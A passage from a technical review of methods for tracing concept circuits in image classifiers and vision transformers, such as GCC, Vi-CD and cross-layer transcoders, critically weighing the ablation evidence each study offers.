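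Cao and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. In every layer tested, the integrated-gradient score of a single unit correlated at more than 0.6 with how much removing that unit changed the later unit's patches. The correlation was weaker for larger sets of units, whose combined effect is harder to predict from individual scores. Choosing units by the size of their connecting weights did only slightly worse. On average, removing the units NeurFlow chose replaced 8 percentage points more of the top patches in ResNet-50, and about 1 point more in GoogLeNet, than removing those chosen by weight.

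The selected units also mattered for classification. Masking them at one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking the same number of random units had little effect. Keeping only the selected units preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. These results are stronger evidence for the choice of units than for the links between groups.

The best case study concerns images that ResNet-50 wrongly labels "bee". *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Younghyun Kim and colleagues, 2024) had argued from image captions that the network associates flower petals with this class. Cao and colleagues found groups of units for pink petals, green background and bees in the network's last stage. Many of the wrongly labelled images strongly activated the petal and green groups. When the researchers masked either group, the examples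 they show were no longer labelled "bee", while masking random units changed almost nothing. This is direct evidence that the network used these units, which captions alone can't provide. To check the groups' names, Cao and colleagues found the images whose "bee" logit fell most when they masked each group. Those images did contain petals or green backgrounds.

NeurFlow's written explanations are less reliable. Cao and colleagues showed GPT-4o, which takes images and text, the patches for groups in neighbouring layers and asked it to describe how the earlier features combine into the later one. Its account for "great white shark" was sensible. But they prompted it to find visual matches, so it could do the same for two groups that look related but have little influence on each other.

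### Correlated concepts in ConceptFlow

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) links concepts between the filters of a convolutional network without using gradients. The method starts with a fixed list of labelled concepts. For handwritten digits, the list has 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and digits. For ten kinds of animal, it has 49 concepts, including colours, body parts, habits and species.

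To find a filter's concepts, ConceptFlow creates an image of the pattern the filter detected, overlays it on the original picture, and runs the result through the whole network. A final attention layer, trained with the rest of the network, scores how relevant each concept is. A filter's score for "corner" therefore reflects how the whole network responds to an altered picture, not only what the filter computes.

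ConceptFlow repeats this for many images, then compares two filters in neighbouring layers. For concept $i$ at the earlier filter and concept $j$ at the later one, it calculates the absolute rank correlation $P_{ij}$ between their scores. It divides by the sum of the row to get a transition value:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_k P_{ik}}$$

Ignoring a tiny constant that the full formula adds to each entry, correlations of 0.9, −0.6 and 0 become transitions of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Correlations of 0.09, −0.06 and 0 give the same transitions, because the division removes their overall strength. Because the formula takes absolute values, a concept can also "flow" into another that becomes less relevant when the first becomes more relevant.

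For the digit 7, Mu and colleagues found transitions from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape", and then to "digit 7". For seals, the sequence went from black and furry to tail and claws, then to muscle and habits such as being fast, and finally to "seal". These sequences match the way people would describe the images, but correlation can't establish that the earlier filter produced the later concept. Corners and sevens occur together in the images, so their scores could rise together even in filters that don't influence each other.

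Mu and colleagues tested the links by cutting connections between filters. In the three-layer digit network, which sorts digits into odd and even, cutting about 30% of connections along the concept pathways reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Cutting nearly 95% of the other connections left accuracy at about 60%. The pathways clearly included important connections, but these may have been the ones with the largest weights, since filters with strong connections are more likely to have related responses. Comparing them with other connections of equal weight would test this explanation.

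The animal network had to separate carnivores from herbivores, and cutting its pathways lowered accuracy to as little as 40%, which is worse than guessing. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that they had disrupted essential semantic structure. But with a 60:40 split between the two answers, a broken network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%.

### Nodes and links compared

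| Method | Node | Weight of a link | Images behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCC | Centre of a cluster of cut-out segments | Share of segments that a small step moves closer to the later concept | One class |
| ICAT | Centre of a cluster of feature vectors from all classes | Contribution to a later concept's alignment score | One photograph |
| NeurFlow | Group of units with similar top patches | Sum of normalised integrated-gradient scores | Top patches from one class |
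| ConceptFlow | Labelled concept at one filter | Normalised rank correlation | A collection of images |

The choice of node affects which comparisons are possible. VCC clusters each class separately, so "wheel" in the tow truck graph and "wheel" in a school bus graph are different nodes, even if the network represents both wheels the same way. Kwon (2025) notes in *Granular Concept Circuits* that VCC also needs a set of images from one class. ICAT's shared dictionary can show that two classes share a concept. NeurFlow's groups differ by class, but they consist of the network's own units, which a researcher can switch off directly. Cao and colleagues object that VCC doesn't identify which parts of the model are responsible for its concepts.

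Links for a class and links for a photograph can also differ and both be correct. Suppose that "road" supports a later "truck" concept in half of the photographs and counts equally against it in the rest. VCC would give the link a weight of about 0.5 and probably discard it as insignificant, while ICAT could find a strong link, positive or negative, in every photograph. A class graph is therefore a poor guide to an unusual photograph. An ICAT graph fits the individual photograph better, but its links may be absent from other photographs of the same class.

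## Testing links by switching units and features off

Gradient-based methods draw the links first and then check them by ablation. Kwon's method, Granular Concept Circuits (GCC), uses ablation from the start to measure the links. It switches off one unit, reruns the next layer, and records which units there respond less. It also starts from a photograph instead of a class and produces several circuits for it, each intended to represent one concept.

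### Following a concept forwards from one unit

GCC begins with root units, which are units for which the photograph's activation ranks in the top 1% across the whole dataset. Let $a$ be the activations of a root unit's layer, $\hat a$ the same activations with the root unit set to zero, and $f_j$ the activation of unit $j$ in the next layer. The Neuron Sensitivity Score is unit $j$'s share of the total drop:

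$$d_j = \max\big(0,\ f_j(a) - f_j(\hat a)\big), \qquad S_{NS} = \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}$$

Units that become more active without the root unit count as zero, so GCC finds no inhibitory links.

A strong dependence can still join two units that seem to have nothing in common. GCC therefore compares the images that most excite each unit. If $T_{\text{src}}$ and $T_{\text{tgt}}$ are the top images of the earlier and later unit, the Semantic Flow Score is

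$$S_{SF} = \frac{|T_{\text{src}} \cap T_{\text{tgt}}|}{|T_{\text{src}}|}$$

Suppose the root unit responds to wheels, the next layer has four units, and each unit has ten top images:

| Next-layer unit | Activation | Activation without the root unit | Sensitivity score | Shared top images | Flow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
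| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A link has to pass both thresholds. The flow score's threshold is the layer's average, here 0.2. Kwon sets the sensitivity score's threshold by fitting an extreme-value curve to the scores above the 90th or 95th percentile. If that threshold is 0.25, only unit A qualifies. GCC then switches off unit A, looks for links to the next layer, and continues until no link passes.

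Given a photograph of a scoreboard, the search found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, the flags and a clock. Because the search doesn't require a class to be specified, it can also find circuits that different classes share. Kwon found a "wheel" circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans, which VCC would have split into separate nodes for each class.

The flow score favours links between units whose concepts are similar. A wheel unit may contribute to a bus unit, but if its top images are close-ups of bicycle wheels, the two units share no images and GCC drops the link. This selection partly explains the orderly sequences in the published circuits, such as the peacock circuit in which blue tones lead to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

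Many links in the published ResNet-50 circuits join units with the same number, such as unit 861 in four successive blocks of the third stage. A residual connection adds each block's input to its result, so zeroing unit 861 in one block subtracts the same amount from unit 861 in the next, even if the filters in between don't use it. Such a link shows that the network carries a feature forward, but gives little evidence of how it builds new ones.

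### Switching off whole circuits

To test the circuits, Kwon zeroed all their units for 100 random ImageNet photographs and recorded the average logit. For comparison, Kwon zeroed the same number of units chosen either at random or from outside the circuits.

| Units set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 | – |
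| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 | 8.60 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 | 2.35 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 | 1.74 |

The last average is the published one. The four networks' figures actually give 1.60, which doesn't change the conclusion.

For three transformers, Kwon measured accuracy because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits. The units were the hidden dimensions of each MLP. Switching off the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while switching off random units lowered it to 72.76%. Without the circuits, Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, lost 45 percentage points, and the plain ViT lost 18.

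The circuits clearly contain units that the networks use. But the comparison with random units exaggerates how much more these units matter, because GCC selects strongly active units, while a random unit may already be close to zero, so zeroing it would change little. Comparing the circuits with equally active units outside them would be a stricter test. Zeroing all of a photograph's circuits at once also can't show that each circuit represents a single concept.

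One example tests circuits separately. ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. In the network's last block, the "schipperke" logit rose most when Kwon zeroed a circuit whose top images looked like soccer balls. When Kwon doubled circuits instead, the logit rose most for one whose top images looked like schipperkes. Both results fit the circuits' apparent meanings, but they come from one photograph, and the last block is close to the output.

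The evidence for individual links is weaker. Removing the links with the highest sensitivity scores from the last block of ResNet-50 reduced performance, and restoring those links before the others raised it quickly. But performance fell and rose slightly faster when links were ranked by an older method from Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), which multiplies activations by gradients. So, at least in that block, ablating each link did not rank the links better than using gradients.

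Thirty-three people also rated the circuits on a five-point scale, giving them 3.65 for relevance to the photograph, 4.0 for diversity of concepts, and 4.45 for how well a circuit represented several photographs together. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought GCC captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC. These ratings measure whether the circuits make sense to people, and the flow score had already removed many links that would not have made sense to them. Kwon acknowledges that some strong connections remain hard to interpret, and that strict thresholds can spread one concept over several circuits.

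### Switching off sparse features

ViSAE, the toolbox that Li and colleagues presented in *Inside the Visual Mind*, applies the same idea to sparse features, which are less likely than single units to respond to unrelated things. They assembled 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts for it. The vocabulary has four levels, loosely modelled on areas of the human visual system:

- primitives, such as colours, edges and curves
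- textures and shapes
- objects and their parts
- scene-level concepts, such as "jumping" and "above".

Li and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP transformer's activations for these images. They named each feature by finding a matching concept in CLIP's embedding space, where related images and words lie close together. By their measure, the new vocabulary made the names 28.7% more accurate than existing vocabularies did. But the features come from CLIP and the naming also relies on it, so if CLIP fails to distinguish two concepts, the names may contain the same error.

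To trace a circuit, ViSAE encodes the activations at one layer, sets a feature such as "lights" to zero, and decodes the result. It runs the decoded activations through the next transformer block and encodes the output with that layer's autoencoder. If the activation of "bus" falls from 6 to 4.5, the link from "lights" to "bus" has a weight of 1.5. The baseline of 6 should come from a run that also passes through the autoencoder, but with nothing removed. Otherwise the autoencoder's reconstruction error would count as an effect of removing "lights". ViSAE's circuit for a school bus starts with colours and ends with "bus" and "flashing lights", an order similar to the one Chen and colleagues found.

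ViSAE also looks for reasons behind mistakes, by comparing the concepts active in correctly and wrongly classified images of the same class. Li and colleagues did this for 1,900 misclassified images from 38 classes and described seven types of failure:

- confusing a part with the whole
- missing a key concept
- relying on objects that often occur together
- misleading motion
- age bias
- relying on the background
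- colour bias.

For canoes that the model labelled "paddle", the distinguishing concepts included "holding", "people" and "water". The shares of the seven types range from 5.3% to 23.7% and are all multiples of 1/38, so they seem to be shares of classes instead of images. A concept that is more common in the mistakes may not have caused them. Zeroing the concept in each image, as ViSAE already does to trace circuits, would test whether it did.

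Li and colleagues edited concepts in WaterBirds, a dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background. Their example of a waterbird on land, whose label changed after they removed "tree" and "rock", came from this dataset. Across the dataset, concept editing improved accuracy on the worst group by 48.2%, which was 23.8% better than existing methods. This result is much stronger evidence than a single photograph that the classifier uses background concepts and that the edits affect them.

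Removing a background concept can also do harm. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this on WaterBirds with models that score named concepts and then classify the image from those scores. Deleting one model's weights for background concepts without retraining it raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 23.2 points over land and 53.2 points over water. Training had balanced the bird concepts against the background ones, and the deletion upset that balance. Researchers therefore need to check again which group has the lowest accuracy after an edit. Li and colleagues define the worst group as waterbirds on land, and a gain for that group would mean less if another had become the worst.

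Many features also have little effect on the output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that only 10–15% of units and sparse features could steer the model. Suppressing sparse features improved results on WaterBirds and two other tasks, and worked best in the middle layers.

### Circuits made of connections

If an "edge" unit contributes to both a "wheel" unit and a "window" unit, zeroing the "edge" unit affects both. Cutting only its connection to the "wheel" unit would separate its effect on "wheel" from its effect on "window". *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method for finding circuits of connections in vision transformers.

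The nodes in Vi-CD are whole attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is a sum of their outputs, Vi-CD can change what one node contributes to a later component without changing the other contributions. Vi-CD saves computation by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node, which leaves about 2,000 possible connections in a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads.

Vi-CD doesn't set contributions to zero. For each photograph $x$, it uses a second version, $\tilde x$, in which an image-editing model has removed the object and filled in the background. If $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, a later component receives

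$$\sum_u \big(i_u\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_u)\, r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $i_u$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three components contribute 4, 2 and 1 for a zebra, and 1, 2 and 0.5 once the zebra is gone. With only the first connection in the circuit, the later component receives 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5, close to the original 7. If the method used zeros, it would receive 4.

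The search tests one connection at a time by replacing its contribution with the one from the edited photograph and measuring the change in the target class's logit. If the change is below a threshold, the connection stays out of the circuit for the rest of the search. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified photographs per class and set the thresholds to preserve more than 80% of the original performance.

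In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their target class almost perfectly. At similar accuracy, they were about ten times smaller than circuits from the best competing method, which estimates the effect of each replacement with integrated gradients. A simpler method based on a single gradient did little better than removing connections at random. Gradients had ranked links well in the last block of ResNet-50, where only a short computation remained before the output, but over a whole transformer, the gradient at one point was a poor guide to what a connection contributed.

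This measure of faithfulness is lenient because it uses only images of the target class. A "zebra" circuit that raised the zebra score for every photograph would do just as well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits of two classes. The combined circuit could tell the two classes apart without further training.

The edited photographs also limit what the circuits can contain. In the example, the second component contributes 2 with or without the zebra, so its connection never appears important, even if the model relies on it. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the circuits focused on the object. But a classifier that recognised waterbirds by the water would still receive information about the water through connections outside the circuit. To find that shortcut, an analyst would have to edit the background instead.

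Circuits for similar classes overlapped more. Those for two breeds of corgi shared many connections, and the "revolver" circuit was closest to those for rifles. Circuits for the same class also varied when the researchers used different photographs. Their overlap, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 connections each with an overlap of 0.6 share 150. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, where several sets of connections can do the same job. Connections with effects close to the threshold could also produce this variation, because a different sample would push some over it.

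Their best causal evidence comes from attacks in which printed words mislead CLIP, such as "orange" written across a picture of something else. To find a circuit for the attack, they compared images with and without the text. They then averaged the change that the text caused in each component of the circuit and removed that direction from the component's output.

| Added text | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
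|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Changing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. The table shows results at a steering strength that cut attack success by about 90%, so the accuracy on clean images is more informative. That accuracy fell only slightly when the circuits for large and small words were changed, which suggests that these circuits carry the influence of the text and little else, while the border circuits also affect ordinary recognition. Changes to the early layers alone were enough to weaken the attacks.

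Vi-CD identifies which components exchange information, but not what the information is. An attention head may handle several concepts, and Kim and colleagues point out that this makes circuits of heads difficult to interpret. A "zebra" circuit, for example, supports the model's score for the class "zebra" but doesn't identify where the model represents stripes.

### Circuits for abstract concepts

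An abstract concept such as "angry" has no fixed appearance. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed that vision transformers recognise such concepts from concrete stand-ins, like fire or an upset face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced circuits for 3,000 of these images in CLIP and DINOv2. The nodes of these circuits are features from transcoders, sparse networks that replace each layer's MLP.

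They weighted each link by the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the later feature. To measure a feature's importance, they gave the target word's logit a value of 1 and passed that value backwards in proportion to the link weights, much as LRP does, but only through positive links. The resulting score is called MassFlow.

In CLIP, the total MassFlow per layer peaked at layers 0–1 and 4–5, counting from 0, and fell sharply after layer 6. Features for colours, shapes and other simple properties had the largest share of MassFlow throughout, while the shares of features for objects, abstract concepts and text grew gradually with depth. DINOv2 showed broadly the same pattern. In CLIP, images containing printed words had a distinct kind of path, from simple visual features to text features. This fits the evidence from the attacks that the influence of printed words can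 be separated from ordinary recognition.

In MassFlow, early layers tend to collect credit from everything that follows, so the early concentration doesn't mean that CLIP represents "angry" in its early layers. Every complete path starts at the image, and MassFlow counts the same credit again at each step backwards. Credit can also skip later layers through the residual stream. Suppose half of a logit's value comes from a layer 8 feature that depends entirely on layer 1, and the other half comes directly from layer 1. Layer 8 then has a total of 0.5 and layer 1 has 1. The peak at layers 4–5 is more informative, because this tendency alone would produce a steady decline.

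Ding and colleagues asked three annotators to judge whether 300 links between abstract words and the important concrete features standing in for them made sense. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. The feature names came from a language model's descriptions of the icons, and a feature in an icon could be named only after a concept present in that icon. This makes the names plausible for each image but doesn't guarantee that the feature responds to the named concept.

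The researchers also added random noise to the outputs of features on the circuits' most important paths. When these features accounted for half of the MassFlow, strong noise reduced the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. Noise in randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The selected features therefore matter to the prediction, and this result doesn't depend on the gradients used to select them.

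But to recover nearly the full logit, Ding and colleagues had to keep an additional 3–4% of strongly active features from outside the circuits. About 5% of the model's 589,824 transcoder features are active in a typical image. Even if the 3–4% refers only to active features, it amounts to roughly 900–1,200 features, compared with an average of 162 in a circuit. The traced features were still necessary, because a random circuit of the same size failed even with all the outside features restored.

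### What ablation can miss or invent

Backup pathways can hide the effect of an ablation, and they affect GCC and Vi-CD differently. Suppose a "bus" unit takes the larger of two inputs, one from a "wheels" unit and one from a "windows" unit, and both are 4. GCC would find neither link, because zeroing either unit alone leaves the result at 4. A search like Vi-CD's would find one link, because discarding the other makes it essential. The search would then report half of the mechanism as the whole, and which half it reports might depend on the order in which it tests the connections.

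Links that are each correct can also form a misleading path. Suppose switching off unit A lowers unit B from 10 to 6, and unit C equals B up to a limit of 5. Switching off B reduces C from 5 to 0, so the links from A to B and from B to C both look strong. Yet switching off A leaves C at 5. GCC and ViSAE measure each link only as far as the next layer, so an analyst who wants to claim that a colour contributed to "bus" should switch off the colour and check whether "bus" changes.

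Zeroing can also produce unnatural activations, even with sparse features, which are usually zero. For example, zeroing the "vehicle" feature for a school bus while "yellow" and "flashing lights" stay active may create a combination that no photograph produces. Later layers may respond to it erratically, which would affect the measured drop. Random noise has the same problem. Values from an edited photograph are more natural, but mixing two runs can still create a state that neither photograph would produce.

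Testing every combination would solve the problem of backups, but there are too many to test. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so switching them off one at a time takes 2,048 runs, while testing every combination would take more than $10^{600}$. Kwon therefore describes single-unit scores as a first-order approximation. Zeroing a whole circuit tests one larger combination, and Vi-CD's search tests a sequence of them, but both leave nearly all the others untested.

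## Reading links from a sparse substitute for the network

The links between sparse features aren't stored anywhere in the network, so researchers measure them image by image. In the Base transformer, an MLP with 3,072 units lies between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. How much the first feature affects the second depends on which of those units the image activates. Another approach is to train a sparser model to reproduce the network's computation, then read the links from that model's weights.

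### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which few entries are active, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) then introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Chen and colleagues adapted to vision transformers in September 2026.

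In a CLT, each layer $l$ has an encoder that reads the MLP's input $x^l$. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one, so the prediction for layer $l$ draws on features from all layers up to $l$:

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'}$$

The function $\phi$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. In a 12-layer transformer, first-layer features write to 12 layers and last-layer features to one, which makes 78 decoder matrices in all. Training fits them together by minimising

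$$\sum_l \lVert y^l - \hat y^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i^l \rVert\, z_i^l\big)$$

Here $y^l$ is the real MLP output, and $d_i^l$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Because tanh levels off, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

The extra decoders are meant for concepts that a network builds up over several layers. If four MLPs in a row each strengthen the concept "wheel", four separate transcoders need four wheel features, but a CLT needs only one.

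Chen and colleagues trained CLTs with 6,144 features per layer on 250 million ImageNet tokens, including class tokens. Larger dictionaries and more active features reproduced the MLP outputs better but were harder to interpret. As a compromise, they chose about 35 active features.

### Global links and interference

In the residual stream, whatever a feature writes stays available to later layers. The weight of a link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is therefore the inner product of what $s$ writes before $t$'s layer and what $t$'s encoder looks for:

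$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Suppose a layer 2 feature writes (1, 0) at layer 2 and (1, 1) at layer 3, and a layer 4 feature has the encoder vector (0.5, 1). The writes add up to (2, 1), so the weight is 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 2.

This weight measures sensitivity without using any photograph, but many large weights are meaningless. A 12-layer CLT with 6,144 features per layer has 73,728 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so the decoder vector of "fur" may overlap with the encoder vector of "keyboard" by accident. If the two features are almost never active together, the overlap does no harm, and training is unlikely to remove it.

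Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

| Link | Raw weight | Both features active | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental overlap | 2.0 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Working link | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |

The result is their global concept circuit. They call it input-invariant, but the co-activation rates depend on the images used to measure them. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a similar correction in language models, found that it can turn extremely small weights into strong links. The correction also hides inhibition. If "fur" reliably keeps "car" inactive, the two are never active together, so their link gets a weight of zero.

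The inner product also leaves out attention, so it misses all information passed between tokens. A global link can show "yellow" and "grid" combining within one patch, but not a wheel in one patch contributing to a "bus" feature in another.

### Testing the global circuit

Chen and colleagues used the global circuit to choose the ten concepts per class that they removed in their ablation test on CLIP and DINO. They also tested a supervised transformer and two other ways of choosing the ten concepts, by raw weight alone and by co-activation alone. The table gives average accuracy.

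| Model | Intact | Random concepts | Top co-activation | Top raw weight | Top reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The co-activation column is a better control than random concepts, many of which may be inactive. For CLIP and the supervised model, the reweighted links picked out concepts that were much more important than those picked out by raw weights or co-activation alone. For DINO, the advantage over raw weights was only 0.05, smaller than the unexplained gain of 0.06 from removing random concepts from CLIP. In all three models, the test supports the choice of concepts more than the links between them.

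Chen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts by finding concepts with a large global weight that rarely appear with the class in a broader collection of photographs. In the supervised model, they found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had reported. But accidental overlap can also produce a large weight between concepts that rarely occur together, so a new candidate would need an ablation test.

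### Circuits for one photograph

For a single image, Chen and colleagues weight each link by activation times gradient, as Ding and colleagues did. If "wheel" has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation raises "vehicle" by 0.5, the link's weight is 1.5. They sum these weights over token positions and keep the most influential nodes and links to form the instance concept circuit. A concept absent from the image has no links in this circuit, even if its global weights are large.

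When everything else was ablated, the CLT circuits preserved more of the class score than circuits built from sparse autoencoders of the same size and sparsity. Removing the CLT circuits also lowered the score more. On CLIP, the average advantages were 24.4% and 22.1%, respectively.

The circuits were also useful for editing. On WaterBirds, Chen and colleagues traced one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. Features in both circuits should represent the birds, so they ablated the features that appeared in only one. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.60 for the best competing method. Accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. They didn't report accuracy for either kind of bird over water.

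### Differences between CLIP, DINO and a supervised model

The global weights, summed by layer, had a different profile in each network. CLIP's strongest links were between deep layers, and DINO's were between shallow and middle layers. The supervised transformer's links were mostly between neighbouring layers, and a "cat" concept appeared as early as layer 8 in its graph for cats.

Chen and colleagues connect these profiles to what the models do well. For example, they argue that DINO's links between colours and textures explain why it performs well at tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison includes only one network for each type of training. Each profile also comes from a separately trained CLT, so some of the differences could reflect how well each CLT fits its network.

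### Running the network with transcoder outputs

If a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduces the computation, the network should still work with the CLT's outputs in place of the real ones. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested this on CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (April 2026). They trained CLTs with 16 times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, then replaced the MLP outputs in more and more layers. Errors from each replaced layer carried over into the next.

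The table shows accuracy in per cent for the version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches and CLTs that keep the 128 largest features.

| Images | Original | Class token, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers | All tokens, all layers, separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 | 53.89 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 | 39.54 |
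| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

The good results for the class token are weak evidence because the patch tokens still went through the original MLPs, and the class token could collect their information through attention. Removing the class token's MLP outputs altogether would show how much the classification depends on them.

The CLT lost about 10 points on CIFAR-100 in the harder test of replacing everything. Smaller patches helped, and with 16-pixel patches the best CLT lost only 1.2 points on ImageNet-100. Separate transcoders for each layer did slightly better than the CLT in the full replacement, so the additional decoders didn't make the substitute more accurate.

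The reconstruction was worst around layers 7–9, where it explained about 86% of the variation in the MLP outputs, compared with at least 96% in the first and last layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model were also the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had the same number of active features, the reconstruction left more than 40% of the variation in those middle layers unexplained.

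Chatzoudis and colleagues also divided each predicted MLP output among the layers that contributed to it, using the same projection as SRD's sharing ratio. Patch tokens relied mainly on features from the same layer, while the class token relied on features from many layers. For the last layer's output, leaving out the top contributing layer lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four of the 12 layers preserved accuracy. On COCO, leaving out the top contributing layer lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

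### Right outputs by a different route

A sparse substitute can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example, which Olah describes as very preliminary. The original model computes the absolute value of each position of its input separately. When one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the substitute, a transcoder, learned a feature for that input. The original model has no such feature, but the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of three.

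In Olah's example, the transcoder replaces only one layer, which limits how far it can diverge from the original. A CLT has more freedom because its features can skip layers. To demonstrate this, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026). The first layer checks whether input $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. The second layer checks whether both are true. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

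The loss encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so the feature's penalty before the tanh is 2 per unit of activation, compared with a total of 4 for four separate features. Once an early feature is active, using it to predict later layers adds little to the loss.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 continues the text of a software licence. The separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering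 these features changed the verb form in other texts. The CLT had no such features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true computation in these models, so the CLT's account of the licence could be right. Ameisen and colleagues provide some evidence for CLTs. In their language-model graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. But when they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the two models' responses diverged more with each layer. When they used separate transcoders, they also found "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other over several layers, a process that the CLT's graph hides. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring sparse features, several groups have reproduced many of the original findings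 with their own versions of the method. This makes coding errors less likely, but any bias in the loss would affect every group that uses CLTs.

For vision transformers, the evidence is indirect. In Chatzoudis and colleagues' CLTs, the patch tokens drew mostly on features from their own layer, so the CLTs didn't assign all the computation to early features. The class token drew on many layers, which is harder to interpret. This could reflect how CLIP gathers information, or it could come from the CLT's bias toward features that write to many layers.

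Chen and colleagues' ablations can't show whether the CLT's links match the network's own steps. Suppose a network goes from "yellow" to "school vehicle" to "bus", but the CLT links "yellow" directly to "bus". Ablating "yellow" would lower accuracy whether or not the network used the intermediate step. A better test would be to block what one layer passes to the next and check whether the later concept disappears, as Lange and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues say their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

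### Keeping the original computation between layers

The residual replacement model avoids most of this problem by replacing less of the network. Kim and colleagues built it from the sparse autoencoders they used in their survey of 6,600 features. It represents the residual stream after each layer as a set of sparse features plus an error node for whatever the features miss, and it keeps the original attention and MLP steps between layers. Its links join only neighbouring layers, whereas a CLT's links can skip layers.

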